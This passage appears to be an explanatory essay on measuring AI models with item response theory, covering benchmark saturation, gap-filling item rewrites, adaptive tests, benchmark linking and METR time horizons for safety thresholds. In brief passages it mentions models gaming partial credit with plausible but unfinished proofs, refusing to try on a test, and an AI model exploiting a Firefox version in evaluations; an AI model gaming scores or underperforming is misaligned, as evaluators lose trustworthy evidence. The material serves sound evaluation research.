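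Part of the reason is that picking the highest estimates also picks those that are high by chance. With few models, some items will happen to separate the better models from the worse ones perfectly. The best-fitting curve for such an item is a vertical step, so its estimated discrimination grows without limit.

The researchers reduced the problem by regularising the fit, which means adding a mild assumption that extreme values are unlikely. The 25 items then kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. This is a large improvement, but even 68% leaves a considerable error in the information curve, because information depends on the square of discrimination. An item that keeps 68% of its discrimination has only 46% of its estimated information at its own difficulty. An item that keeps 28% has only 8%, and the true standard error of a test made of such items would be three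 to four times what the evaluator calculated.

That test had nearly a hundred models in each half, whereas PSN-IRT estimates four parameters for each item from 12 right-or-wrong answers, and the guessing rate depends mainly on the four weak models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues interpret an unusually high guessing rate as a sign that models may have seen the item in training. But if all four weak models guessed on a four-option question, at least three would be right about 5% of the time. On the 14,042 items of MMLU, about 700 would look suspicious by chance.

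Zhou, Huang and colleagues checked the stability of their estimates by refitting the method to random subsets of the items. The new estimates had correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 with the original ones. But they used the same 12 models for every subset, so the check doesn't show how stable the estimates would be with different models. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) added uncertainty estimates to the method and found that it could statistically distinguish only a small fraction of the model pairs on a 12-model leaderboard.

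Sun and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by giving every item the same discrimination. A standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters supported this choice for 21 of their 25 benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, however, rejected equal discrimination on all eight of its benchmarks, where discrimination varied about tenfold. The two papers used different benchmarks and different numbers of models. With only 12 models, Sun and colleagues may have too little evidence to justify separate values even if items do differ. When they tried to fit two or three abilities instead of one, most of the fits didn't reach a stable solution, so their data can't rule out a construct shift either.

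Sun and colleagues also removed one model at a time and estimated all the difficulties again. The average correlation between the new and old estimates was at least 0.97 on every benchmark. This suggests that no single odd model distorted the estimates much, but each new estimate shares 11 of its 12 models with the old one, so the correlation was bound to be high. Evaluators with enough models should also compare estimates from two separate halves of the models, which is a stricter test, and keep near-copies of the same model in the same half.

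In the broadest study of the problem, *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated results for imaginary models and items, modelled on six popular benchmarks. They chose the true values themselves, so they could check how well the usual tools recovered them. They compared four tools, including the neural network method behind PSN-IRT, in 18,000 conditions.

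The traditional tools sometimes couldn't finish the calculation on large benchmarks. The tools that can handle large benchmarks gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Both conditions are common in AI evaluation, where a leaderboard may consist of a dozen strong models and a handful of weak ones. A neural network may therefore give unreliable results even if it runs smoothly on 40,000 items.

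### Items that every model passes or fails

Items at the ends of the scale may have no finite difficulty estimate, which is a more basic problem than a shortage of models. If every model fails an item, its difficulty could be just above the best model's ability or far above it. The results become more likely the higher we set the difficulty, so the estimate goes to infinity. If every model passes an item, the estimate goes to negative infinity. Similarly, a model with a perfect score gets an infinite ability estimate.

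*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* removed items on which all models had the same result, because they contain no information about differences between the models. Removing them does not harm the estimates of the models' abilities. But an evaluator who then draws a Wright map may conclude that the benchmark has no items above the best model's ability, even if it has dozens that no model has solved.

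The other way is to add an assumption about which difficulties are plausible, as Sun and colleagues do. Every item then gets a finite difficulty, but for an unsolved item that difficulty comes from the assumption and the amount of testing. With the 12 evenly spaced models and their assumption, an item that every model fails would get a difficulty of about 3.7 after four attempts per model and about 5.6 after 32. All unsolved items with the same number of attempts get almost the same difficulty, whether they are contest problems or famous open questions. Rescaling then puts them all at 1, so they look equally hard and no gaps appear among them.

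It is better to list the unsolved items separately, as the table for the invented benchmark does with its olympiad problems, and to do the same with items that every model passes. The evaluator can usually add weaker models until some of them fail the easiest items, but there may be no stronger model to add for the hardest ones. People who can solve some of the unsolved problems could take the test instead, although problems that are harder for people aren't always harder for models.

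Demand ratings don't depend on whether anyone has passed or failed an item, so they can show whether unsolved items differ in the kind of work they need. But the top rating covers everything from level 5 upwards, so two unsolved items could get the same rating even if one is far harder.

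## How can the gaps be corrected?

Each way of correcting a benchmark works for some faults and not for others.

| Fault at a given level | What can correct it | What can't |
|---|---|---|
| There are no items | New items, or a link to another test that has them | Choosing more carefully among the existing items |
| The items carry little information | Items nearer that level, or finer scoring | Running the same items again |
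| The scores reflect something else | Better answer keys, marking or answer formats | More items with the same flaw |

An evaluator should check the marking and the answer keys first. The weak model lost marks on the invented mathematics benchmark because it answered in sentences, so the evaluator should change the scorer to accept sentences instead of adding more problems.

### New items at the missing level

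The 100-item benchmark used earlier to explain precision is imprecise for a model at θ = 3, with a standard error of 0.54, because its hardest items are at b = 1. Adding twenty items at b = 3, each with a discrimination of 1, would raise the information at θ = 3 from 3.5 to 8.5 and cut the standard error to 0.34. Adding twenty items with the old mix of difficulties would only cut it to 0.49. The items at b = 3 would also halve the standard error at θ = 4, from 0.85 to 0.43, but would make almost no difference at θ = −1.

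A developer can calculate in advance how many items a level needs:

items needed = (information required − information now) / information per new item

Detecting an improvement of one unit requires test information of about 8. The benchmark provides only 1.4 at an ability of θ = 4, so it needs 27 new items with difficulty b = 4 and a discrimination of 1. With a discrimination of 0.5, each new item would provide a quarter as much information, and the benchmark would need 106.

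It is harder to know that a new item has a difficulty of b = 4. The usual evidence is that models of known ability sometimes pass it and sometimes fail. If every model fails, the developer has to rely on a theory of what makes problems hard or on people who can solve some of the problems.

If a test can't be made longer, improving measurement at one end reduces precision at the other. Replacing 20 of the benchmark's 60 easiest items with 20 at b = 3 would improve measurement at θ = 3 nearly as much as adding them, but would raise the standard error at θ = −3 from 0.36 to 0.42.

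The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, faced this trade-off in PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds. It made PISA for Development, a version for low- and middle-income countries, where many students were too weak for the ordinary test to measure well. The OECD (2018) reported that only about 23% of students in these countries reached the minimum proficiency level in reading, compared with an average of 80% in OECD countries.

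The project's Strand C tested young people who were mostly out of school. According to the OECD's *PISA-D Strand C Technical Report*, it had more items at the low levels than earlier rounds of PISA, so it described weak performance better. But this left room for fewer items at the high levels, so the report combined everyone at Level 2 and above into one group. That was a sensible trade-off for a population with few strong readers. The easier items were also useful in OECD member countries, where the OECD credits the project with improving PISA's measurement of low performers.

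AI models don't get tired, so a benchmark can usually keep its old items when it gains new ones. The costs of running the benchmark and writing good items limit its size.

### Rewriting items to a target difficulty

Writing items is expensive if experts have to aim for a precise difficulty. Sun and colleagues partly automated the work with BenchFill, which fills a gap by rewriting items from either side of it:

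1. The program sets its target at the middle of the gap and picks the four items closest to it in difficulty.
2. A language model, MiniMax-M2.7, rewrites each of them into four new versions. Its prompt includes up to 16 other items near the target, with their difficulties.
3. GPT-5.4 rejects versions with a wrong reference answer.
4. The models that the researchers used to estimate the original difficulties attempt the remaining versions. The program keeps its earlier estimates of these models' abilities and finds the difficulty that best explains their results.
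5. The new versions join the pool, and the closest ones become the starting points for the next round.

The search ends when a version's difficulty is within 0.01 of the target on a scale from 0 to 1, or after eight rounds. At least three human experts then check that the selected item is correct.

Sun and colleagues used this procedure to add three items to each of eight benchmarks. The combined width of the three widest gaps fell by 21% to 39%, with an average of 33%. Three items placed exactly in the middle of the widest gaps would have reduced it by 35%. This ideal figure is below 50% because other gaps become the widest once the original ones have shrunk. A simpler method, which produced the same number of rewrites from randomly chosen items, reduced the width by 18%. All 24 of BenchFill's final items passed the human check.

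Narrowing a gap is useful only if the benchmark then detects progress it would have missed. To test this, the researchers gave three models extra training meant to improve them around one gap, then ran each model 32 times on an AIME benchmark of 30 contest problems. None of the three improvements was statistically significant on the original problems, but all three were significant after one BenchFill item was added.

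The published averages imply that almost all of this gain came from the new items. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained two correct answers in 960 attempts at the original AIME26 problems, but went from failing all 32 attempts at the added problem to solving it in all 32. The other two models gained 23 and 27 correct answers in 32 attempts at their added items.

The training seems to have taught a narrow technique or one type of problem, since a general rise in ability would also have shown on the original items. The experiment shows that a gap can hide this kind of progress, but not how often that happens in ordinary training, because the researchers created the situation deliberately. Another new item of the same difficulty might not have shown the improvement either, if it needed a different technique.

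### Harder in what way?

BenchFill searches for items that models pass at a certain rate, and the experts check whether the answers are right. Neither step ensures that harder items are harder because they require more mathematics. The examples Sun and colleagues publish suggest that this is true of some harder items but not others.

One original problem in AIME25 divides a disk with two perpendicular diameters and 25 random line segments, each joining points in different quarters of the edge. The solver has to find the expected number of regions. The probability that two segments cross depends on which quarters their ends are in, so the solver has to consider several cases. The easier rewrite has one diameter and eight chords that run from one half of the circle to the other. The estimated difficulty fell from 0.750 to 0.674 because any two of those chords cross with probability one half,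 so the solver doesn't need to consider separate cases.

A chess problem from another benchmark was enlarged from 6 black rooks on an 8 × 8 board to 7 on a 9 × 9 board, and its estimated difficulty rose from 0.864 to 0.886. The larger version requires much the same idea but has more to keep track of. The increase is very small given the uncertainty in such estimates.

A third rewrite changed a single number in a problem about logarithms. The solution method stayed the same and the answer went from 901 to 91, yet the new version fell in the middle of a gap where there had been no items. Some models may have seen the original during training and remembered the answer. If so, changing the number made the problem harder only by removing an unfair advantage. That would be a good reason to rewrite it, but the new version wouldn't test more advanced mathematics.

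An evaluator can check for this by rating the demands of each original and its rewrite with rubrics like those described earlier. A rewrite that requires more steps but no better reasoning may still fill the gap for an evaluator measuring how reliably a model completes long tasks.

Rewritten questions also resemble their originals. Sun and colleagues released a version of AMC23 with 80 questions instead of 40, but if many of the new questions rely on the same trick as an old one, the usual formula will overstate how much information the new ones add.

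Sometimes a benchmark has enough items at every level but too many at some. Removing items changes how much each level counts, though it can't fill a gap where there are too few. Sun and colleagues also tried removing items from eight mathematics benchmarks until the rest were more evenly spread. They then compared each benchmark's ranking of 12 models with the average ranking from the other seven. The average correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93, while removing the same number of items at random left it at about 0.90. More than half of the improvement came from Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.79, and three of the eight benchmarks didn't improve.

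### Giving credit for part of a task

If most models fail an item completely, a scorer can get more information from it by giving credit for partial success. Suppose that a proof is worth two marks and that proving its key lemma is worth one. The lemma has a difficulty of 1, the whole proof has a difficulty of 3, and both have a discrimination of 1. With several possible marks, the information is

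information = sum over all possible marks of (slope of the mark's probability)² / (the mark's probability)

For an item with only two results, this gives the same answer as the earlier formula. The table compares the two ways of marking the proof.

| Ability θ | Information with credit only for the whole proof | Information with credit for the lemma too |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.018 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.273 |
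| 3 | 0.250 | 0.273 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

Credit for the lemma gives six times as much information about a model at θ = −1 but almost no more about a model at θ = 5, because that model nearly always proves the lemma. Partial credit for an easier step therefore helps only at the floor. To separate the strongest models, the scorer would have to reward something harder than what currently earns full marks, such as a proof of a more general result.

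*Claude Mythos Preview*, notes on Anthropic's tests of the model of that name, has examples of both kinds of marking. The model solved all 35 hacking challenges in Cybench in all ten attempts, so Cybench can't distinguish it from a better model, however many more attempts Anthropic makes. In another test, the model tried to attack version 147 of the Firefox browser. Of 250 attempts, 181 (72.4%) succeeded fully, meaning the model ran code of its own choosing, 29 succeeded in part and 40 failed. A better model could turn partial successes into full ones, but a score that counted any success, which was 84.0% here, would miss that improvement.

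All 250 attempts involve the same browser version, Firefox 147, and the model relied on four bugs. The result may be a precise measure of how well the model attacks that version, but it is much weaker evidence of its general hacking ability.

Partial credit can also introduce new errors into scores. A model might learn to write a plausible opening to a proof it can't finish, or a marker might give credit for length. Each step that earns credit should therefore be an achievement in its own right, and evaluators should check that models with more partial credit also complete more of the easier tasks.

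### Scales with no maximum

A task can also be scored on a scale with no fixed maximum. If two models both write a correct program for sorting a large file, a pass/fail test gives them equal scores, but a score based on running time separates them if one program takes ten seconds and the other takes two. Among models that always write correct programs, however, this score measures only efficiency. A developer who wanted to measure correctness would need harder programming tasks.

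Ratings based on direct competition have no maximum either. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

On leaderboards such as WebDev Arena, people compare web pages built by two models and vote for the better one, and these votes determine the models' ratings. Leaving draws aside, a model rated 100 points above its opponent has a 64% chance of winning, and a model rated 800 points above has a 99% chance. A new model can always get a higher rating than the previous best, and the opponents become stronger as developers release new models.

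The ratings become imprecise if a model has no opponents near its level. If it wins every comparison, its lead could be 800 points or 2,000. Voters' judgment can also limit the ratings. If voters can't tell a very good program from an excellent one, they may choose the page with nicer colors, and the rating will increasingly measure design.

### Choosing items to suit the model

A benchmark may have suitable items for every model, but most of the items each model answers may still be unsuitable for it. Adaptive tests avoid this by choosing each item based on the answers so far. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*.

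They first used the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every item in six popular benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. To test a new model, their program always starts with the same item. After each answer, it re-estimates the model's ability and picks the unused item that provides the most information at that estimate. It stops after a fixed number of items or when the standard error of the estimate is small enough.

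Suppose the current estimate is θ = 0 and two items are left. One has b = 0 and a = 1, so its information is 0.25. The other has b = 1 and a = 2, so its information is 0.42. The program picks the second item, although the first matches the model's estimated level exactly. If the estimate were θ = −1, the items' information would be 0.20 and 0.07, and the program would pick the first.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on saved copies of six models from different stages of their training. They compared it with two methods that choose items at random, one that reports ordinary accuracy and one that estimates ability with item response theory. These are the results with 100 items per benchmark:

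| Measure | Random items, accuracy | Random items, ability estimate | Adaptive items, ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank on a similar benchmark (lower is better) | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Fluctuation between saved copies (lower is better) | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Correlation between score and training time (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The first row is their measure of validity. Most of its improvement came from estimating ability instead of counting correct answers, and with 500 items the choice of items made almost no difference. The second row measures variance, where the improvement came mainly from choosing suitable items.

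The third row measures saturation, on the assumption that a model keeps improving as it trains. In the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 HellaSwag items fluctuated around the same level, while the adaptive estimate kept rising. The benchmark still had items that could show progress, but the easy items obscured that progress in the overall accuracy.

Adaptive selection also avoided many faulty questions. Random sets of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 questions with known labelling errors, compared with 0.01 for the adaptive sets. Questions with wrong answer keys are often poor at separating stronger models from weaker ones, so the program rarely selects them.

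The measure of validity shows only that results on one benchmark predict results on another meant to test the same ability, such as ARC Challenge and MMLU. Both use multiple-choice questions, so a model that has trouble with the format could do badly on both. The method could then predict the second score very well without measuring the knowledge either benchmark is meant to test. Choosing items for their discrimination can even favor those that depend on format, if they separate the models most sharply.

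Selecting items cannot add information that the items don't provide. On the 100-item benchmark, an adaptive test could measure a model at θ = −1 with a standard error of 0.35 using only 33 of the easy items. For a model at θ = 4, the standard error is 0.85 even with all 100 items.

Hofmann and colleagues note that a new model that outperforms all the original ones will quickly reach the items that none of them solved. These items all have practically the same estimated difficulty, so the program can't use the estimates to pick suitable ones. The researchers recommend regularly updating the estimates with results from newer models.

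### Linking an easy test to a hard one

If one benchmark covers low levels and another covers high levels, evaluators can link them (place both on a single scale) instead of building a new benchmark for the whole range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) linked 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores from 179 models.

Their equation has the same form as the two-parameter model, but it treats a whole benchmark as if it were one item:

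score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model should score 50%), and α is the benchmark's slope. A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

Epoch AI uses this equation in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to these two.

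As with a single item, a benchmark with a steeper slope measures capability more precisely, but over a narrower range. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from a score of 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI.

A model that has taken both an easy test and a hard one can link the two. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, with 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of contest problems, and 19% on FrontierMath. If both benchmarks had a slope of 0.1, the equation would put this model 12.7 points above the difficulty of the contest problems and 14.5 points below that of FrontierMath, so FrontierMath would be 27 points harder. A model that had taken only the contest problems and scored 50% would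 then be 27 points below one that had taken only FrontierMath and scored 50%.

A link based on one model would be unreliable, because that model might be unusually good at contest problems. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. When they relaxed this rule, most capability estimates stayed similar, but more models had surprisingly high or low ones.

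A person often can't take both tests, because fatigue and practice would affect the second result. In the 2015 round of the international test TIMSS, fourth-graders in five countries instead took either the regular mathematics test or an easier one, assigned at random, so the two groups should have been equally able on average. Evaluators can run the same AI model on both tests.

### When no model connects two tests

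Giving every model both tests isn't enough if each model is at the floor of the hard test or the ceiling of the easy one. Suppose the easy test has a difficulty of 0, the hard test has a difficulty of 8, and both have a slope of 1. A weak model with an ability of 0 scores 50% on the easy test and 0.03% on the hard one. A strong model with an ability of 8 scores 99.97% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one.

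If the hard test and the strong model both move up to 12, the strong model still scores 50% on the hard test, and its score on the easy test rises to 99.999%. The weak model's score on the hard test falls to 0.001%. With a few hundred questions in each test, nobody could tell these results from the previous ones. The scores show that the tests are far apart, but they give no upper limit on the distance.

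When there is no real connection between two tests, a computer program will usually still estimate the distance between them, but the result depends partly on statistical choices. Ho and colleagues added a small penalty for extreme values, which stops the estimates from going to infinity. The current index uses a different statistical method, and Epoch AI treats a score of zero as 0.1%.

Epoch AI reduces the problem by including a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. This ensures that each model has some informative results, but those results could all come from easy benchmarks. For any two particular benchmarks, there may also be no model that scores in that range on both.

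Few models had done well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the scores came from the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this probably led them to overestimate how difficult those benchmarks are.

FrontierMath has a gap of this kind. In the results described earlier, five models scored between 73% and 98% on the revised Tier 4, but only between 0% and 3% on the open problems of FrontierMath Erdős. None of them can be used to connect the two tests, because none has informative scores on both. A somewhat better model might not help either, because it could reach 100% on Tier 4 while still solving very few of the open problems. Connecting the tests requires a third test of intermediate difficulty, with models that score in the middle of its range and also get informative scores on one of the other two.

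A weak link also makes it hard to combine public and private results. According to the *Epoch AI* entry in the same collection of notes, Anthropic built its own version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Because the internal results have few connections to the public ones, scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

### Can one number describe every model?

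The equation assumes that every benchmark measures the same capability and that models differ only in how much of it they have. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true, but the equation works fairly well for many benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a single capability number for each model explained an average of 81% of the variation between models.

The exceptions vary by company. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, and several did worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If only one company's models took both a programming test and a picture test, the estimated difficulties of the two tests would depend on which company's models the evaluators used.

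The assumption fails more badly when people are included. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people solve nearly all of the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do about as well as chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single ordering of people and models can fit both results, so the paper uses four separate skills.

Construct shift is a particular risk when linking tests over a long range. Neighbouring tests may measure nearly the same ability, so each link fits well, even though the tests at the two ends measure very different things. Evaluators can look for this by building separate scales for different subjects and seeing whether they agree. Epoch AI publishes such scales for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, and a model can do better on one of them than on the general index.

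Linking also carries over the faults of the original benchmarks. The equation predicts that a sufficiently capable model will score 100%. If wrong answer keys had limited a perfect solver to 62% on the original FrontierMath Tier 4, the equation would have put that solver's ability only slightly above the benchmark's difficulty.

Even with good links, equal distances on the scale may not represent equal improvements. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. Lewis (2026) disagrees, arguing in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps like those on a thermometer.

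An experiment by Ho and colleagues supports Lewis's doubts. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted the scores about as well. Going from 89% to 99% takes the same improvement as going from 50% to 60% on the straight line, but about six times as much on the S-shaped curve. The scores aren't enough to tell which curve is right, so claims that progress has sped up or slowed down need more caution than claims that one model is better than another.

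### Do the newly visible differences matter?

Extending a test's range reveals differences between test-takers who used to get the same score, but those differences might not matter. Research on gifted children provides unusually long-term evidence on whether they do.

In the early 1970s, the psychologist Julian Stanley began giving very able 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American college entrance test usually taken at about 17. Tests for their own age couldn't distinguish between these children because they scored near the top. On the SAT, their scores spread out widely, and some did better than most of the older students.

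Stanley's successors, Camilla Benbow and David Lubinski, followed several groups of these children for decades. Even among the most able 1% in mathematics, those with the highest SAT scores at 13 later earned more doctorates and patents than those with the lowest. The harder test had therefore revealed differences that predicted later achievement. The scores may also have caused some of the later difference, because they helped children get into advanced courses.

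A 13-year-old and a 17-year-old with the same SAT score may have used different abilities to reach it. Stanley and Benbow argued that many of the younger students hadn't yet studied the mathematics on the test, so they had to reason their way to answers that older students could get from methods learned at school.

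## What can a safety decision rest on when a test's range is limited?

Before releasing a new model, some AI developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out AI research with little human help. They define in advance a threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. If the model scores low, they may conclude that it lacks the ability, but if it scores at the test's ceiling, they learn only that its ability is at least as high as the test can measure.

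### When does a low score show that a model is safe?

The conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it scored low needs four premises:

1. A model with the ability would have scored higher.
2. Nothing unrelated to the ability lowered the score, such as the answer format, a broken tool or the model's refusal to try.
3. The test covers every skill that could lead to the harm.
4. The model wouldn't do much better outside the test, where people can give it more attempts, better tools or extra training.

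Suppose a developer is worried about attacks on hospitals with outdated software, and its model fails to break into any of ten extremely well-defended computer networks. The first premise is false here, because a model could be capable of attacking those hospitals and still fail all ten tests. If the developer switches to copies of hospital networks and the model fails because its tools keep crashing, the second premise is false. Allowing more attempts can also change the results substantially, as it did for the small model Tmax-9B on command-line tasks.

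A test can also rule out the danger even if it is much easier than the dangerous task. A model that can't fix a simple bug can't run a research project on its own, so a bug-fixing test is good evidence of safety as long as models fail it.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can run such a project. A model that can run one would fail the bug-fixing test 2% of the time, and a model that can't would fail it 90% of the time. If the new model fails, the developer's estimate drops to about 0.6%. A few years later, models that can't run a research project fail the test only 5% of the time. Passing then raises a 20% estimate only to 20.5%, so the test has become almost useless for this decision, although its items haven't changed.

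A perfect score on that test shows that the model can fix bugs, provided it hadn't seen the answers. It doesn't show that the model is dangerous. It also doesn't rule out that the model is more dangerous than an older one with the same score, since the new model could be far better at fixing bugs.

### Precision at the threshold

A safety decision depends on whether a model's ability is above or below a threshold, so precision matters most near that threshold. Suppose a developer using the 100-item benchmark from the earlier explanation of precision wants at most a 5% chance of clearing a model whose ability is exactly at the threshold. The developer can then clear a model only if its estimated ability is at least 1.645 standard errors below the threshold. This margin is about 0.36 units if the threshold is θ = 0, but about 0.9 units if it is θ = 3, where the benchmark has few suitable items.

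The larger margin causes more false alarms. A model half a unit below the threshold would be cleared about three quarters of the time at θ = 0, but only about a fifth of the time at θ = 3. The developer could clear more models by accepting a smaller margin, but would then miss a larger number of dangerous ones.

If a model is several units below the threshold, even a crude test is enough.

The threshold is hard to place on the scale because developers usually describe it in words, such as being able to do a certain job, and somebody has to judge which test results match that description. The standard error doesn't include mistakes in this judgment.

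### What Anthropic used when its tests ran out

In February 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. One question was whether the model could automate the work of entry-level researchers at the company. According to the card, as quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), the model had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, and these tests could "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out" that level of autonomy.

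Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

A developer can survey its staff about the threshold directly, so a survey can't run out of range as a test can, but the answers are imprecise. In the card's survey of 16 staff, estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as much work in the same time. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, and Anthropic had picked them at random, about one in six of their colleagues could still have disagreed. The staff may also share blind spots, and they work for the company that wants to release the model.

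Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model itself acts against people's wishes). It adds that Opus 5 shows no new worrying traits related to this risk.

This comparison avoids having to locate the threshold, but it needs tests that neither model saturates. Some existed, including FrontierMath Tier 4, on which Opus 5 scored well below Claude Fable 5.1. The comparison also depends on how accurate the earlier assessment of Fable 5 was.

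In its next general review of its models' risks, in August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company replaced those tests with an index combining many benchmarks, along with a measure of how far models can substitute for researchers.

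An index of this kind can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate, but someone still has to decide which value corresponds to the threshold. Measuring how well models can substitute for researchers comes closer to what Anthropic wants to know, but it is harder to do consistently because the researchers' work changes as the models improve.

### How METR turns test results into hours

METR's own tests report ability in units that are easier to relate to a job. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish such tasks in minutes, because the hour refers to how long people take.

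Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR estimated horizons from 228 software tasks:

1. Software engineers attempted each task, typically about four times in total. METR averaged the times of the successful attempts, using the geometric mean. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid timings and used an expert's value instead.
2. Each AI model attempted the tasks several times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure.
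3. METR fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t.

The curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is higher for better models, and β is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which is 2 to the power α/β. With t in minutes, a model with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6 has a horizon of 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same model succeeds on 14% of tasks that take people eight times as long. If the developer wants 80% success instead of 50%, the model's horizon is about 13 minutes.

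The curve has the same shape as item response theory's item curves, but it uses human time instead of estimated difficulty. This works only if tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

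### Why the estimates grow uncertain near the longest tasks

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Suppose the longest tasks in a test are 20 that take 16 hours each, and a model completes 12 of them. If the curve's slope, β, is 0.6, the model's horizon is about 26 hours, which is longer than any task in the test. With a success rate one standard error higher, the horizon would be about 45 hours, and with one standard error lower, about 15. If β were 0.3 instead, the same 12 successes would give a horizon of about 41 hours. Without longer tasks, it is hard to tell which value of β is right.

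METR's test had few tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do, so it couldn't set a tight upper limit on the model's time horizon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra gives the estimate as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra adds that METR more often had to guess how long people would take on the long tasks.

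In January, METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged test as nearly saturated.

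The human times add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that if the human times were off by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, but a decision about whether a particular model has reached a threshold depends on that model's horizon.

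### METR's figures for November 2026

In its November update, METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

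The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times its lower end, which at that pace is about 13 months of progress. A 12-hour horizon in early February would have grown to nearly 70 hours by early November, well above 27. The February estimate may have been too high, since a horizon of 5.3 hours would have grown to only about 30. The new tasks may also be harder than earlier tasks of the same length.

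Adding longer tasks only partly solves the shortage of difficult items. Cotra doubts that the time horizon will keep its meaning for work that takes people weeks or months, because people can divide most such projects into shorter tasks. A project may take a year because it contains a lot of work, even if no part is especially difficult. A model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any length, although Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work.

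Other research tasks have no answer that a program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. A count of useful evaluations can't show this improvement while it stays at zero, so METR now has to deal with a floor as well as a ceiling in its tests.

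OpenAI and Google have published data on how their own staff use AI, and these data don't depend on a fixed set of tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with METR-style time horizons that he extrapolated from a general index of capability. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than benchmark tasks.

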